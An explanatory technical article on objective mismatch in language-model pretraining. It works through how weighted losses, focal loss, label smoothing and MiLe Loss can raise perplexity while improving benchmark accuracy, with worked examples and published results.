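# Why a pretraining loss that improves downstream benchmarks can raise validation perplexity: objective mismatch in language-model training

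## How language models are trained with cross-entropy and judged by perplexity and benchmarks

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or part of one) that could come next. Developers train the model by lowering its cross-entropy on a very large body of text. They then judge it by its perplexity, which is the exponential of cross-entropy, on text kept out of training, and by downstream benchmarks, which are sets of questions and tasks usually scored by accuracy. Larger models trained on more text tend to do better on both measures, but some changes to training improve benchmark accuracy while making the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

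### Cross-entropy and perplexity

*Language Models* (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023) introduces the prediction task with an unfinished sentence about "Natural Language", which most readers in the field would complete with "Processing". The network computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1, so any probability one token gains must come from the others. The text needs no labelling, because the right answer at every position is the next token in the document. During pretraining, the first and longest phase, an optimiser adjusts the network's parameters in many small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss. The result is the base model, which developers may fine-tune on narrower data or train further with rewards.

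The loss on one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 0.5 gives 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and 0.01 gives 4.61; the loss has no upper limit. Cross-entropy is the unweighted average of these losses over all tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of that average. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, compute it by pooling the tokens of all documents in the test set before averaging.

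Suppose a text reads "She poured the tea into saucers", and a model that has seen the first three words gives the next three tokens these probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| into | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| saucers | 0.02 | 3.91 |

The mean loss is 1.61 nats and the perplexity is 5, the same as for a model that hesitated evenly between five tokens at every step. "Saucers" accounts for 81% of the total. Raising its probability from 0.02 to 0.04 would bring the perplexity down to 3.97, whereas raising "into" from 0.8 to complete certainty would bring it only to 4.64. Cross-entropy is sensitive to the tail, the few tokens with very high loss, and a model can improve on the bulk of easy tokens without making up for a little damage there. (A rule of thumb for reading small differences: 0.01 nats of extra loss is about 1% of extra perplexity, at any level.)

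### Why no other loss should win on perplexity

Write p(x) for the true probability that token x follows a given context, meaning how often it would do so in an endless supply of the same kind of text, and q(x) for the model's probability. The expected loss at that position is −Σ p(x) ln q(x). Adding and subtracting Σ p(x) ln p(x) splits it in two:

−Σ p(x) ln q(x) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x) + Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)]

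The first term on the right is the entropy of the text, the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect predictor, and no model can change it. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the model's, which is never negative. This follows from the inequality ln y ≤ y − 1, which is an equality only at y = 1. Setting y = q(x)/p(x), multiplying by p(x) and summing over tokens gives Σ p(x) ln [q(x)/p(x)] ≤ Σ [q(x) − p(x)] ≤ 0. The left side is the negative of the divergence, so the divergence is at least zero. It equals zero only when q and p agree on every token. Averaging over all contexts gives the same result for a whole text.

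Expected cross-entropy is therefore smallest only when the predicted distribution equals the true one. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper, and *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) describes several others. Cross-entropy corresponds to the logarithmic score, as *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) notes.

If the true probabilities of three possible next tokens are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, their entropy is 0.80 nats, and a model that assigns these probabilities has a perplexity of 2.23. A more confident model that assigns 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02 has an expected loss of 0.97 nats and a perplexity of 2.64. The extra 0.17 nats is the divergence of the model's distribution from the true one. Yet both models rank the tokens in the same order, so predicting the top-ranked token is correct 70% of the time with either.

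With unlimited text, a network that can represent the true distribution and an optimiser that always finds the minimum, cross-entropy training recovers the true distribution, and no other loss can give a lower perplexity. Another loss gives the same perplexity if it has the same minimiser and a higher one otherwise. Cross-entropy still gives the lowest perplexity when the network cannot represent the true distribution, because the best model on perplexity is by definition the one with the lowest expected cross-entropy among those the network can represent. With finite text and imperfect optimisation, however, another loss may do better. A real training run lowers the loss on a sample in small steps and then stops, so a different loss or optimiser setting might leave the model with a lower cross-entropy on new text. There is therefore good theoretical reason to expect a change of loss to raise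 perplexity, but this is not guaranteed in any particular run.

### Same text, same tokeniser

The identity also explains why a perplexity means little unless we know which text it was measured on. Source code is more predictable than news, so a model can have a lower perplexity on code without being better at code than at news. Validation loss, the unweighted cross-entropy on held-out text, depends on the mix of text in the same way. For example, *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses 18,523 documents, including web pages, books, Reddit threads, code and Wikipedia, and a different mix would give the same model a different loss. According to *Paloma* (2023), frequent strings dominate such averages and can hide differences on rarer ones. The way long documents are split also affects the result. Biderman and colleagues describe the usual practice of splitting a document into separate chunks as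 long as the model's context window, which leaves the first tokens of each chunk with almost no preceding context and so favours models with longer windows.

The tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, causes a subtler problem. Let a second tokeniser split "saucers" into "sau" and "cers", and let the model give the whole three-word continuation the same probability as before, 0.008. The total loss is still 4.83 nats, now spread over four tokens, and the perplexity falls from 5 to 3.34 although the predictions are identical. Bits per byte repairs this by dividing by the length of the text itself:

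bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × (cross-entropy ÷ ln 2)

Counting the spaces, the continuation is 17 bytes long, and both tokenisers give 0.41 bits per byte.

Bits per byte is not fully independent of the tokeniser, although *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) and many other papers call it a tokeniser-independent version of perplexity. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) calculated the bits per byte of untrained models that give every token in the vocabulary an equal probability. A bigger vocabulary means fewer tokens per byte but a higher loss on each token, and the two effects don't cancel. On English web text, these untrained models score best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. When two models are compared using the same tokeniser and test text, perplexity and bits per byte always give the same ranking.

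Perplexity is harder to compare between companies. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to training based partly on perplexity. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, objected that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said that each laboratory measures its loss on its own private code, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

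### From probabilities to benchmark scores

Most benchmarks for base models are multiple-choice and don't require the model to generate text. The evaluation software appends each listed answer to the question, adds up the log-probabilities the model assigns to that answer's tokens, and takes the answer with the highest total as the model's choice. Accuracy is the share of questions on which that choice is correct.

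Summing log-probabilities favours short answers, because every extra token lowers the total. A four-token answer with a probability of 0.5 at each token has a total probability of about 0.06, so it ranks below a one-token answer at 0.1. Dividing each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens reverses the order. Biderman and colleagues, who maintain a widely used evaluation library, also offer dividing by the number of bytes, which does not depend on the tokeniser. Another option is to subtract the answer's log-probability without the question. *OLMES* (2024) recommends this when answers contain odd wording, such as "Whirlpool bath" instead of "Bathtub".

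Prompts also differ. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the software scores the full text of each answer. In the lettered format, the prompt also lists the answers, and the software scores the letters A to D. The choice of format can affect a score more than the choice of model. On the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions, Biderman and colleagues measured Mistral-7B at 50.1% in the cloze format and 72.4% in the lettered one, while Falcon-7B fell from 40.2% to 25.9%, about what guessing would give. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) scored six Norwegian models under two setups that differed in format, normalisation, metric and averaging, and the ranking largely reversed.

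Other benchmarks have the model generate text. Software may then compare the final number of a solution with the reference, or run a generated program against tests. Many different texts lead to the same number or pass the same tests, so perplexity and the score can diverge. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no score can be strictly proper for exact text and also ignore the wording of an answer. Two models can give the correct result the same total probability but divide it differently among the possible wordings. Any score that depends only on results must rate them equally, while a strictly proper score must rate the first higher whenever it is the true distribution.

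### A right choice from a lower probability

On a multiple-choice question, the gap between the two measures comes down to arithmetic. Schaeffer and Koyejo use an easy ARC item that asks which piece of safety equipment keeps mould spores out of the respiratory system. Here are invented probabilities for two models in the cloze format:

| Continuation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| breathing mask (correct) | 0.10 | 0.08 |
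| safety goggles | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| rubber gloves | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| lead apron | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| anything else | 0.74 | 0.845 |

Model A scores the goggles highest, which is wrong. Model B scores the mask highest, which is right, even though the mask is less likely than under Model A and its loss has risen from 2.30 to 2.53 nats. Both phrases are 14 characters long, so dividing by character count doesn't change which one scores higher. The probability of the goggles fell more than that of the mask, and the probability lost from both went to continuations outside the list, such as "a respirator".

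Schaeffer and Koyejo split the loss on a correct answer into two parts. The first measures how unlikely the model is to give any of the listed answers, and the second measures how unlikely it is to pick the correct one from the list. From model A to model B, the first part rises by 0.52 nats and the second falls by 0.29. Accuracy depends only on the second part, and only on which answer ranks first. Across 49 released models with different tokenisers, they found that most of the variation in bits per byte on four benchmarks was in the first part, which doesn't affect accuracy. Changing the loss may not have the same effect as changing the tokeniser, but the split holds for any model.

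The right answer can also gain probability while accuracy stays at zero, because a wrong answer is still more probable. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale*, point out that on a four-choice question, a model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 will choose it if the rest is spread evenly, but not if one wrong answer holds most of the rest. Using five model families, they measured how much information disappears between loss and accuracy. On about 90% of the harder ARC questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute. After they divided the right answer's probability by the total probability of the listed answers, the correlation exceeded 0.75 on only 40% of the questions, and converting the result to accuracy weakened it further.

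### Objective mismatch

Objective mismatch is a difference between the quantity that training optimises and the quantity by which people judge the result. The term comes from model-based reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to predict how its surroundings respond to each action and then plans with those predictions. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, found that better one-step predictions did not always come with better control of the task. Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, applied the term to language models. They focused mainly on training with human preferences, but noted that next-token prediction has the same problem, since training scores single tokens and almost every evaluation scores a whole output. *EMO* (2023) describes another mismatch, in which training averages over text that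 people wrote, while a test of generated text averages over text that the model writes.

Serrano and colleagues advise that a loss function should match the evaluation method as closely as possible. Cross-entropy matches perplexity exactly but is only a proxy for benchmark performance, though a good enough one that many researchers report held-out loss alone. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) argues that this practice fails when models are trained on incompatible losses, and reports benchmark results as well. Replacing cross-entropy with another loss gives up the exact match with perplexity, so a rise in perplexity is not very surprising. The benchmark gain is harder to explain, because better text prediction seemed to be what made earlier models more capable. The safety-equipment item shows that a model can get worse at predicting text and still do better on a single question. It does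 not show which changes to training produce this effect across thousands of questions, or whether the gains are large enough to distinguish from benchmark noise.

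## What a loss with unequal token weights teaches a model

The simplest way to change ordinary cross-entropy is to multiply each token's loss by a weight before averaging. The loss at one position is then −w ln q(v), where w is the weight, v is the token that actually came next and q(v) is the probability the model gave it. Standard training sets every weight to 1. The minimiser, which is the prediction with the lowest expected loss, is still the true distribution for some choices of w but not for others. When it isn't, even a perfectly trained model with unlimited text has a higher perplexity than the true distribution would.

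A loss such as cross-entropy is strictly proper because the true distribution is its only minimiser. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) also defines a weaker property. A loss is proper if no prediction does better than the true distribution, even if others do equally well. Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, because any distribution with the same top token as the true one does equally well.

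Strictly proper losses have the same minimiser, but they can still produce different models because real training never reaches it. We can use the minimiser to predict the direction in which a loss pushes a model, but not exactly where a given run will end. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* describes translation models trained first with cross-entropy and then with the Brier score, which is also strictly proper and sums the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome. The second round noticeably improved the translations.

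### Weights that depend on the context

Suppose a developer triples the weight of every token in mathematical text, whatever the token is. In each context, the weight multiplies the whole expected loss by a positive constant, so the minimum stays where the model's prediction q equals the true distribution p. The loss therefore remains strictly proper unless a context has zero weight, in which case every prediction there has the same expected loss.

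On average, tripling a text's weight changes the gradient in the same way as including the text three times. A model with enough capacity would learn the same probabilities with or without the weights, but a limited model has to compromise. For example, a small model that cannot tell two equally common contexts apart must make the same prediction in both. If a certain token follows the first context 90% of the time and the second 50%, the best shared prediction for that token is 0.7 with equal weights and 0.6 when the second context has three times the weight of the first.

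The loss in the second context then falls from 0.780 to 0.714 nats, while the loss in the first rises from 0.441 to 0.551. The unweighted average rises from 0.611 to 0.632, so perplexity rises by about 2%. This may be worthwhile if the benchmark questions resemble the second context.

### Weights that depend on the next token

The minimiser moves once the weight depends on the token that came next. The expected loss in a context is then −Σ w(v) p(v) ln q(v). Let Z = Σ w(v) p(v), the average weight. Dividing the loss by Z does not change which q is best, and it turns the products w(v) p(v) into numbers that add up to 1. What remains is the ordinary cross-entropy of a text whose next-token distribution is

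r(v) = w(v) p(v) / Z

so the minimiser is q = r.

For example, if two tokens have true probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and weights of 1 and 4, probability times weight is 0.8 for both, so the weighted loss is lowest when the model gives each token a probability of 0.5. Cross-entropy on ordinary text then rises from 0.500 to 0.693 nats, and perplexity from 1.65 to 2. In general, the increase in cross-entropy is ln Z minus the average of ln w, where w is a token's weight and Z is the sum of the products. Here it is ln 1.6 − 0.2 ln 4 = 0.193. The increase is zero only if all the tokens that can occur have the same weight.

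A larger weight changes the model's top prediction as well as its confidence. With a weight of 5 on the rarer token, the minimiser is about (0.44, 0.56), so a perfectly trained model would choose a token that is right only 20% of the time. A token with a weight of 0 gets zero probability at the minimiser, and the test loss becomes infinite as soon as that token appears.

Anyone who knows the weights can undo the distortion by dividing each predicted probability by its token's weight and rescaling the results to sum to 1. In the example, 0.5 and 0.5 become 0.5 and 0.125, which rescale to 0.8 and 0.2.

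It is easy to design such a weight by accident. A rule that gives more weight to difficult positions depends on the next token if it measures difficulty by the loss on that token, even though it sounds as if it depended only on the context. Within a single context, such a rule gives a surprising token more weight than an expected one, so the minimiser is r rather than p.

### Focal loss

In focal loss, the weight depends on the model's own probability for the next token. The loss on one token is

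−(1 − q(v))^g ln q(v)

where g sets the strength, and g = 0 gives ordinary cross-entropy. At g = 2, a token the model predicted with probability 0.9 has a weight of 0.01, and a token it predicted with probability 0.1 has a weight of 0.81. The loss comes from object detection, where easy examples of background vastly outnumber the objects.

Suppose one token has a true probability of 0.9, the only alternative has 0.1, and g = 1. If the model gives the first token probability q, the expected loss is −0.9(1 − q) ln q − 0.1 q ln(1 − q), which is lowest at q ≈ 0.774. Compared with predicting 0.9, this raises cross-entropy from 0.325 to 0.379 nats and perplexity from 1.38 to 1.46, but the model still ranks the more likely token first. The best q is below 0.9 because raising q reduces the weight on the common token and increases the weight on the rare one.

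An implementation can also treat the weight as a constant when it differentiates the loss (a stop-gradient). Training then converges when q is proportional to (1 − q)^g p. With two tokens, the model's odds raised to the power g + 1 equal the true odds. The true odds are 9 to 1, so at g = 1 the model's odds are √9 = 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. The cross-entropy is 0.398 nats, slightly worse than without the stop-gradient.

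Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* that focal loss is not strictly proper for any g above zero, but that the prediction that minimises it keeps the top answer of the true distribution. With two options, this prediction is underconfident unless the truth is an even split or a certainty. With more options, it is underconfident whenever its top probability is above 0.5. It can be overconfident when there are many options, g is small and no option is likely, and this last case matters for a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens.

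The true probabilities are recoverable. Charoenphakdee and colleagues derive a formula that replaces each predicted probability q with

h(q) = q / [(1 − q)^g − g(1 − q)^(g−1) q ln q]

and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At g = 1, the predictions 0.774 and 0.226 become 1.83 and 0.203, and after rescaling the first is 0.90, as it should be. The formula has nothing to fit, but it assumes that training has reached the minimiser. In tests on image classifiers it improved calibration on pictures of house numbers and worsened it for a large network on CIFAR-10, a smaller set of everyday objects. A large network with little data tends to become overconfident, and this can cancel the underconfidence from focal loss, so the correction then overshoots.

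For two options, the formula is almost the same as changing the temperature, a number that makes every prediction sharper or flatter. *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness* (Komisarenko and Kull, 2024) shows that training with focal loss is equivalent to sharpening the model's predictions and then applying a particular proper loss during training. Sharpening with a temperature T, where 1/T ≈ 0.95g + 0.85, gives probabilities within 0.001 of those from the exact step. In the paper's example, an outcome that occurs 80% of the time gets a prediction of about 0.62 at g = 2.

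A loss that keeps the same top token at each position can still change benchmark answers, because an answer often has several tokens. Suppose every step has two possible tokens. Answer X's two tokens have true probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, which multiply to 0.24. Answer Y's have 0.2 and 0.96, which multiply to 0.19. Focal loss with g = 1 and a stop-gradient changes these to 0.67 × 0.40 = 0.26 for X and 0.33 × 0.83 = 0.28 for Y. Y is now more probable than X, although no token changed rank within its position. Distorting a model's confidence can therefore raise or lower benchmark accuracy without the model having learned anything different about the text.

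Focal loss has a further problem in language, where several next words are often correct. After "I like playing", "basketball" may have a low probability only because "football" and "golf" also fit. *MiLe Loss* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2023) therefore bases the weight on the entropy of the whole prediction. Some fine-tuning losses do the opposite of focal loss and give unlikely tokens less weight, which sharpens the predictions.

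Some evidence suggests that focal loss improves task performance. In *Beyond Accuracy Optimization*, Rege Cambrin, Gallipoli and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on maths problems and multiple-choice questions, combining cross-entropy with focal loss or with losses from image segmentation. They report an average improvement of 42% in exactly correct answers. But that figure uses the best-performing loss function for each task and comes from fine-tuning on at most 40,000 examples, so it is weak evidence about pretraining.

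### Label smoothing

Label smoothing changes the target rather than the weight, and it is an early and well-documented case of worse perplexity with better task results. Ordinary training treats the token that came next as 100% of the target. Label smoothing gives that token only 1 − α and spreads the remaining α evenly over all K tokens in the vocabulary. The expected loss is then the cross-entropy against this mixture, so the minimiser is

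q(v) = (1 − α) p(v) + α/K

A token that is certain to come next gets a probability of about 0.9 when α = 0.1. Because q(v) never falls below (1 − α) p(v), the extra loss at the minimiser is at most −ln(1 − α), so perplexity rises by at most 11% at α = 0.1 and 25% at α = 0.2.

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models. The paper tested three values of α on English-to-German translation and measured quality with BLEU, which compares the word sequences in a translation with those in a human reference.

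| Smoothing (α) | Perplexity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.67 | 25.3 |
| 0.1 | 4.92 | 25.8 |
| 0.2 | 5.47 | 25.7 |

Perplexity rose by 5% and 17%, within the limits the formula gives. The gain of 0.5 BLEU is modest, and the paper gives no spread between runs. However, increasing the network from four layers to six raised BLEU by the same amount, from 25.3 to 25.8, but lowered perplexity from 5.19 to 4.92. The paper's brief explanation is that the model learns to be less sure, which hurts perplexity but improves accuracy and BLEU.

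Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, tested whether confidence was the whole explanation. Translation software normally uses beam search, which keeps the few partial translations with the highest total probability at each step, so the sizes of the probabilities matter as well as their order. The translation model without smoothing was overconfident, with an average gap of 5.6 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Raising its temperature to 1.13 reduced the gap to 1.8 points. The smoothed model had a gap of 1.9 points with no temperature adjustment, probably because smoothing had cancelled the usual overconfidence on new text.

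Better calibration accounts for only part of the gain in translation. Correcting the unsmoothed model's temperature improved its BLEU score slightly, but not to the smoothed model's level. A wrong temperature does not explain the smoothed model's worse perplexity either, because the unsmoothed model had a lower log loss at every temperature that Müller and colleagues tried.

The distortion itself may even have been harmful. Liang, Wang and Cao (2022), in *The Implicit Length Bias of Label Smoothing on Beam Search Decoding*, argue that smoothing implicitly penalizes long translations. When they kept the smoothed models but reversed the smoothing in the models' predictions, BLEU rose by up to 0.3 with a beam of 4 and up to 2.8 with a beam of 200. This suggests that at least part of the benefit came from the effect of smoothing on training, rather than from the flatter probabilities. The effect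 on length is less certain, because *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition* (2022) reports that smoothing made randomly sampled translations slightly longer and had no discernible effect on the length of beam-search translations.

Smoothing also removes information from a model's predictions. A classifier trained without smoothing gives the wrong answers probabilities that vary from picture to picture, and these show which other classes each picture resembles. Smoothing pushes the wrong answers towards equal probabilities. Müller and colleagues demonstrated the effect by training one network to imitate another on handwritten digits. The teacher network trained with smoothing made fewer errors than the one trained without it (0.59% against 0.67%), but its student made more (0.91% against 0.74%). Similar damage in a language model would raise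 perplexity, which depends on the probabilities of all the tokens that might come next, not only the most likely one.

### Distorted confidence, lost information and the temperature test

A changed loss can thus raise perplexity in two ways. The model may have the right information but state probabilities that are too high or too low, or it may no longer distinguish contexts that need different predictions. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, set out the split:

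cross-entropy = entropy of the text + lost information + calibration error

Calibration error is the average divergence between a prediction and how often each token actually comes next in the contexts where the model makes that prediction. Lost information is the information about the next token that the context contains but the prediction doesn't. A model that ignores the context and always predicts each token's overall frequency has no calibration error, but it loses all the information the context contains about the next token.

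Berta and colleagues proved that the calibration error equals the largest reduction in loss that any function of the predictions can achieve. No such function can remove the other two terms.

The usual adjustment is a new temperature. Dividing the model's scores by T before the softmax has the same effect as raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. A temperature above 1 flattens the predictions and one below 1 sharpens them, and the order of the tokens stays the same. Here is what the best temperature achieves in some small cases, including a three-token one with true probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 (all losses in nats):

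| Case | Loss with true probabilities | Loss after training | Loss at best temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context weights 1 and 3, contexts not told apart | 0.509 | 0.632 | 0.611 |
| Next-token weights 1 and 4 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Focal loss, g = 1, two tokens | 0.325 | 0.379 | 0.325 |
| Focal loss, g = 1, three tokens | 0.802 | 0.824 | 0.803 |

In the first case, the temperature moves the shared prediction from 0.6 back to 0.7, which removes the effect of the weights. The remaining 0.102 nats are lost information, because no function can turn one number into two different predictions for the two contexts. In the second case, no information is lost, and dividing by the weights would fully correct the prediction, but a temperature has no effect on an even split.

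With focal loss and three tokens, the minimiser is about (0.60, 0.26, 0.14). Restoring the true ratios requires multiplying the log-ratio of the first token to the second by 1.52 and that of the second to the third by 1.07. A single temperature cannot do both, because it multiplies every log-ratio by the same factor. In a real model, the same temperature must also work for every context. In an artificial three-class problem, Charoenphakdee and colleagues found a large gap between the refitted and the true probabilities, whereas their own formula nearly recovered the true ones.

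To find out which kind of damage a new loss has done, a developer can compare two models that differ only in their training loss. The developer fits the best temperature for each model on one set of held-out text, then measures each model's loss at that temperature on a second set. Both models need a fitted temperature because the one trained with the ordinary loss may be overconfident too. If the gap in loss between the models disappears, the new loss only distorted the model's confidence. If a gap remains, either the model has lost information or a temperature cannot correct the distortion. Applying the exact inverse of the distortion, where there is one, or fitting a more flexible function can help to tell these apart.

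The label smoothing result could reflect lost information or distortion. The smoothed translation model had a worse log loss at every temperature, as we would expect if it had lost information. But some of the gap might still be distortion, because undoing smoothing requires subtracting α/K from each probability and dividing by 1 − α, which changing the temperature doesn't do. There is also evidence of lost information in image classifiers. In *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and its Impact on Refinement* (2021), training methods that improved calibration often made predictions less informative. Label smoothing did the most consistent damage, and focal loss did less.

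Refitting barely reduces the loss of base models trained in the ordinary way. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested 45 public models and found that a new temperature reduced the loss on recent web text by at most about 0.04%. More flexible corrections reduced it by less than 0.34%, though these gains are only a lower limit on the calibration error. *Information Capacity* (2025) likewise reports that moving the temperature of Qwen3-8B-Base away from 1 increased its loss. So if a base model trained with a different loss improves a lot after refitting, the new loss probably caused the distortion.

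Models that have had further training after pretraining are often overconfident, and comparing their perplexities without refitting the temperature can be badly misleading. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, looked for layers that a trained model could usefully run twice. In Qwen3-1.7B, repeating one set of layers lowered perplexity by 17.1%, but this apparent improvement came entirely from flatter predictions. Raising the temperature of the unmodified model lowered its perplexity by 27.4%. With each version at its best temperature, repeating the layers raised perplexity by 12.2% and reduced accuracy on a set of maths problems from 68.2% to 59.2%.

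Sukthanker and Cameron therefore chose layers by perplexity at the best temperature. Among 13 placements in the larger Qwen3-8B that did not wreck the model, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.79 with average benchmark accuracy, compared with 0.66 for ordinary perplexity. The layers chosen this way improved perplexity at every model size from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, but clearly improved accuracy only at 8 billion.

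## MiLe Loss: weighting uncertain positions on the Pile

MiLe Loss gives more weight to positions where the model is unsure what comes next. Su and colleagues used it to pretrain models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, which did better on most benchmarks than models trained with cross-entropy, while the largest had a slightly higher perplexity. The loss on one token is

−(1 + H)^g ln q(v)

where q(v) is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, H is the entropy of the model's whole prediction at that position, and g sets the strength. At g = 0 this is ordinary cross-entropy.

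If the model puts all its probability on one token, the entropy H is zero and the weight is 1. If it splits the probability evenly between four tokens, H is 1.39 nats and the weight at g = 1 is 2.39. For an even split between 100 tokens, the weight is 5.61. The range widens quickly as g grows, and at g = 5 the three weights are 1, 77 and about 5,500.

### Several right answers

Su and colleagues first tried focal loss, but objected that a valid next word can have a low probability simply because other words fit too. Suppose that after "I like playing" a model gives football a probability of 0.4, tennis 0.3, basketball 0.2 and golf 0.1. Focal loss with g = 1 gives a weight of 0.6 if the next word is football and 0.9 if it is golf, even if the model's probabilities exactly match how often people write each word. MiLe Loss gives a weight of 2.28 in all four cases, because the entropy doesn't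 depend on which word follows.

This answers only half of the objection. MiLe Loss no longer favours the rarer of several valid words, but it still gives the whole context more than twice the weight of a context with one obvious continuation. Entropy is high when many continuations are right, but also when only one is right and the model hasn't learned which, and more training helps only in the second case. Su and colleagues concede that garbled text also produces high entropy, and that a noisy corpus could therefore get too much weight.

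Confident mistakes get almost no extra weight. If the model assigns probability 0.98 to a wrong token, 0.01 to the right one and 0.01 to a third, the entropy is only 0.11 nats and the weight is 1.11. Focal loss would give the same position a weight of 0.99, near the top of its range.

### Does the gradient pass through the entropy?

The formula alone doesn't determine how MiLe Loss behaves in training, because the weight depends on H, which the model computes. An implementation can treat the weight as a constant by applying a stop-gradient, or differentiate it along with the rest of the loss.

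A stop-gradient holds the weight constant during backpropagation, and since the weight depends only on the context, the true distribution still minimises the loss. Any difference in perplexity from a model trained with cross-entropy would then come from limited capacity or unfinished training.

If the gradient passes through H, the model has a second way to lower its loss, which is to become more certain whether or not it is right. The minimiser is then sharper than the true distribution. To see why, write C(q) for the expected cross-entropy of a prediction q, so that the expected loss is (1 + H(q))^g C(q). No prediction has a lower C than the true distribution. A prediction that beats the true distribution on the product must therefore do so through a smaller first factor, which means a lower entropy. Such a prediction nearly always exists. Sharpening the true distribution slightly reduces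 the first factor in proportion to the change, but raises C only in proportion to the square of the change, so a small enough step always pays. (The argument fails where the truth is a certainty or an even split, because a small step there doesn't change the entropy in this way.)

When two tokens have true probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the minimiser at g = 1 assigns the first about 0.88, and perplexity rises from 1.65 to 1.69. The effect is far larger when many tokens are possible. If one token has a true probability of 0.3 and 20 others share the rest equally, the minimiser assigns the first about 0.97. The loss in that context then rises from 2.7 to 4.6 nats, and perplexity from 15 to about 100.

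Ordinary text contains many contexts like the second one, so if the gradient had passed through H, we would expect a large jump in perplexity at g = 1. But the measured rise was only 0.35%. The published perplexities therefore fit a constant weight much better, unless training ended very far from the minimum.

### Training runs and benchmark scores

Su and colleagues trained models of 468 million, 1.2 billion and 6.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of varied text. At each size they trained one model with cross-entropy, one with focal loss and one with MiLe Loss. They later continued training the largest cross-entropy and MiLe Loss models to a total of 200 billion tokens.

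Their main measure was average accuracy on eight tests of commonsense reasoning and reading. Most are multiple-choice. Two of them matter below: BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage, and LAMBADA, in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage. These are the averages when the prompt contained five solved examples:

| Model | Cross-entropy | Focal loss | MiLe Loss |
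|---|---|---|---|
| 468M | 47.68 | 48.51 | 48.92 |
| 1.2B | 51.83 | 52.82 | 52.70 |
| 6.7B | 58.66 | 58.52 | 59.68 |
| 6.7B, 200B tokens | 61.75 | not trained | 63.08 |

MiLe Loss outperformed cross-entropy in every row, by 0.87 to 1.33 points. It also scored higher in every comparison with one solved example or none, by 0.31 to 1.15 points. Su and colleagues conclude that longer training increases the benefit. That holds for prompts with five examples or none, but with one example the 6.7B model's gain shrank from 0.69 points to 0.31.

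Focal loss helped the two smaller models, but on the largest it scored slightly below cross-entropy with all three kinds of prompt. Even its lead over cross-entropy at 1.2B is doubtful, because 0.81 of the 0.99 points in the five-shot test came from BoolQ, where it scored 62.17% and cross-entropy 55.72%. About 62% of BoolQ's answers are "yes", so a model could get that score by always answering "yes". Without BoolQ, the 1.2B averages are 51.3 for cross-entropy, 51.5 for focal loss and 52.3 for MiLe Loss.

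At 6.7B parameters, MiLe Loss raised the five-shot LAMBADA score from 54.01% to 58.16%, which accounts for half of the average gain. The LAMBADA score rose in every other comparison too. LAMBADA is a text-prediction task, but it counts only whether the model's first choice is the right word, which is usually a content word rather than "the" or "of". MiLe Loss could therefore raise this score even if it trades overall text prediction for task performance.

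The largest gains came from TriviaQA, in which the 6.7B models had to answer general-knowledge questions from memory and match the reference answer exactly:

| Solved examples in the prompt | Cross-entropy | Focal loss | MiLe Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.09 | 16.47 | 20.64 |
| 1 | 21.98 | 23.03 | 23.42 |
| 5 | 26.33 | 27.31 | 28.75 |

On WebQuestions, a similar test, the differences between MiLe Loss and cross-entropy were −0.20, +0.10 and +0.40 points, too small to mean much.

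Results were inconclusive on MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The 6.7B models averaged 29.38% with cross-entropy, 28.90% with focal loss and 29.68% with MiLe Loss, where guessing would give 25%. MiLe Loss was ahead by 1.28 points in the humanities and behind by 1.57 in the social sciences. Su and colleagues suggest that the model may find social-science text easier and so learn less from it under MiLe Loss, but with scores this close to chance, the differences may be noise.

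### Perplexity at different strengths

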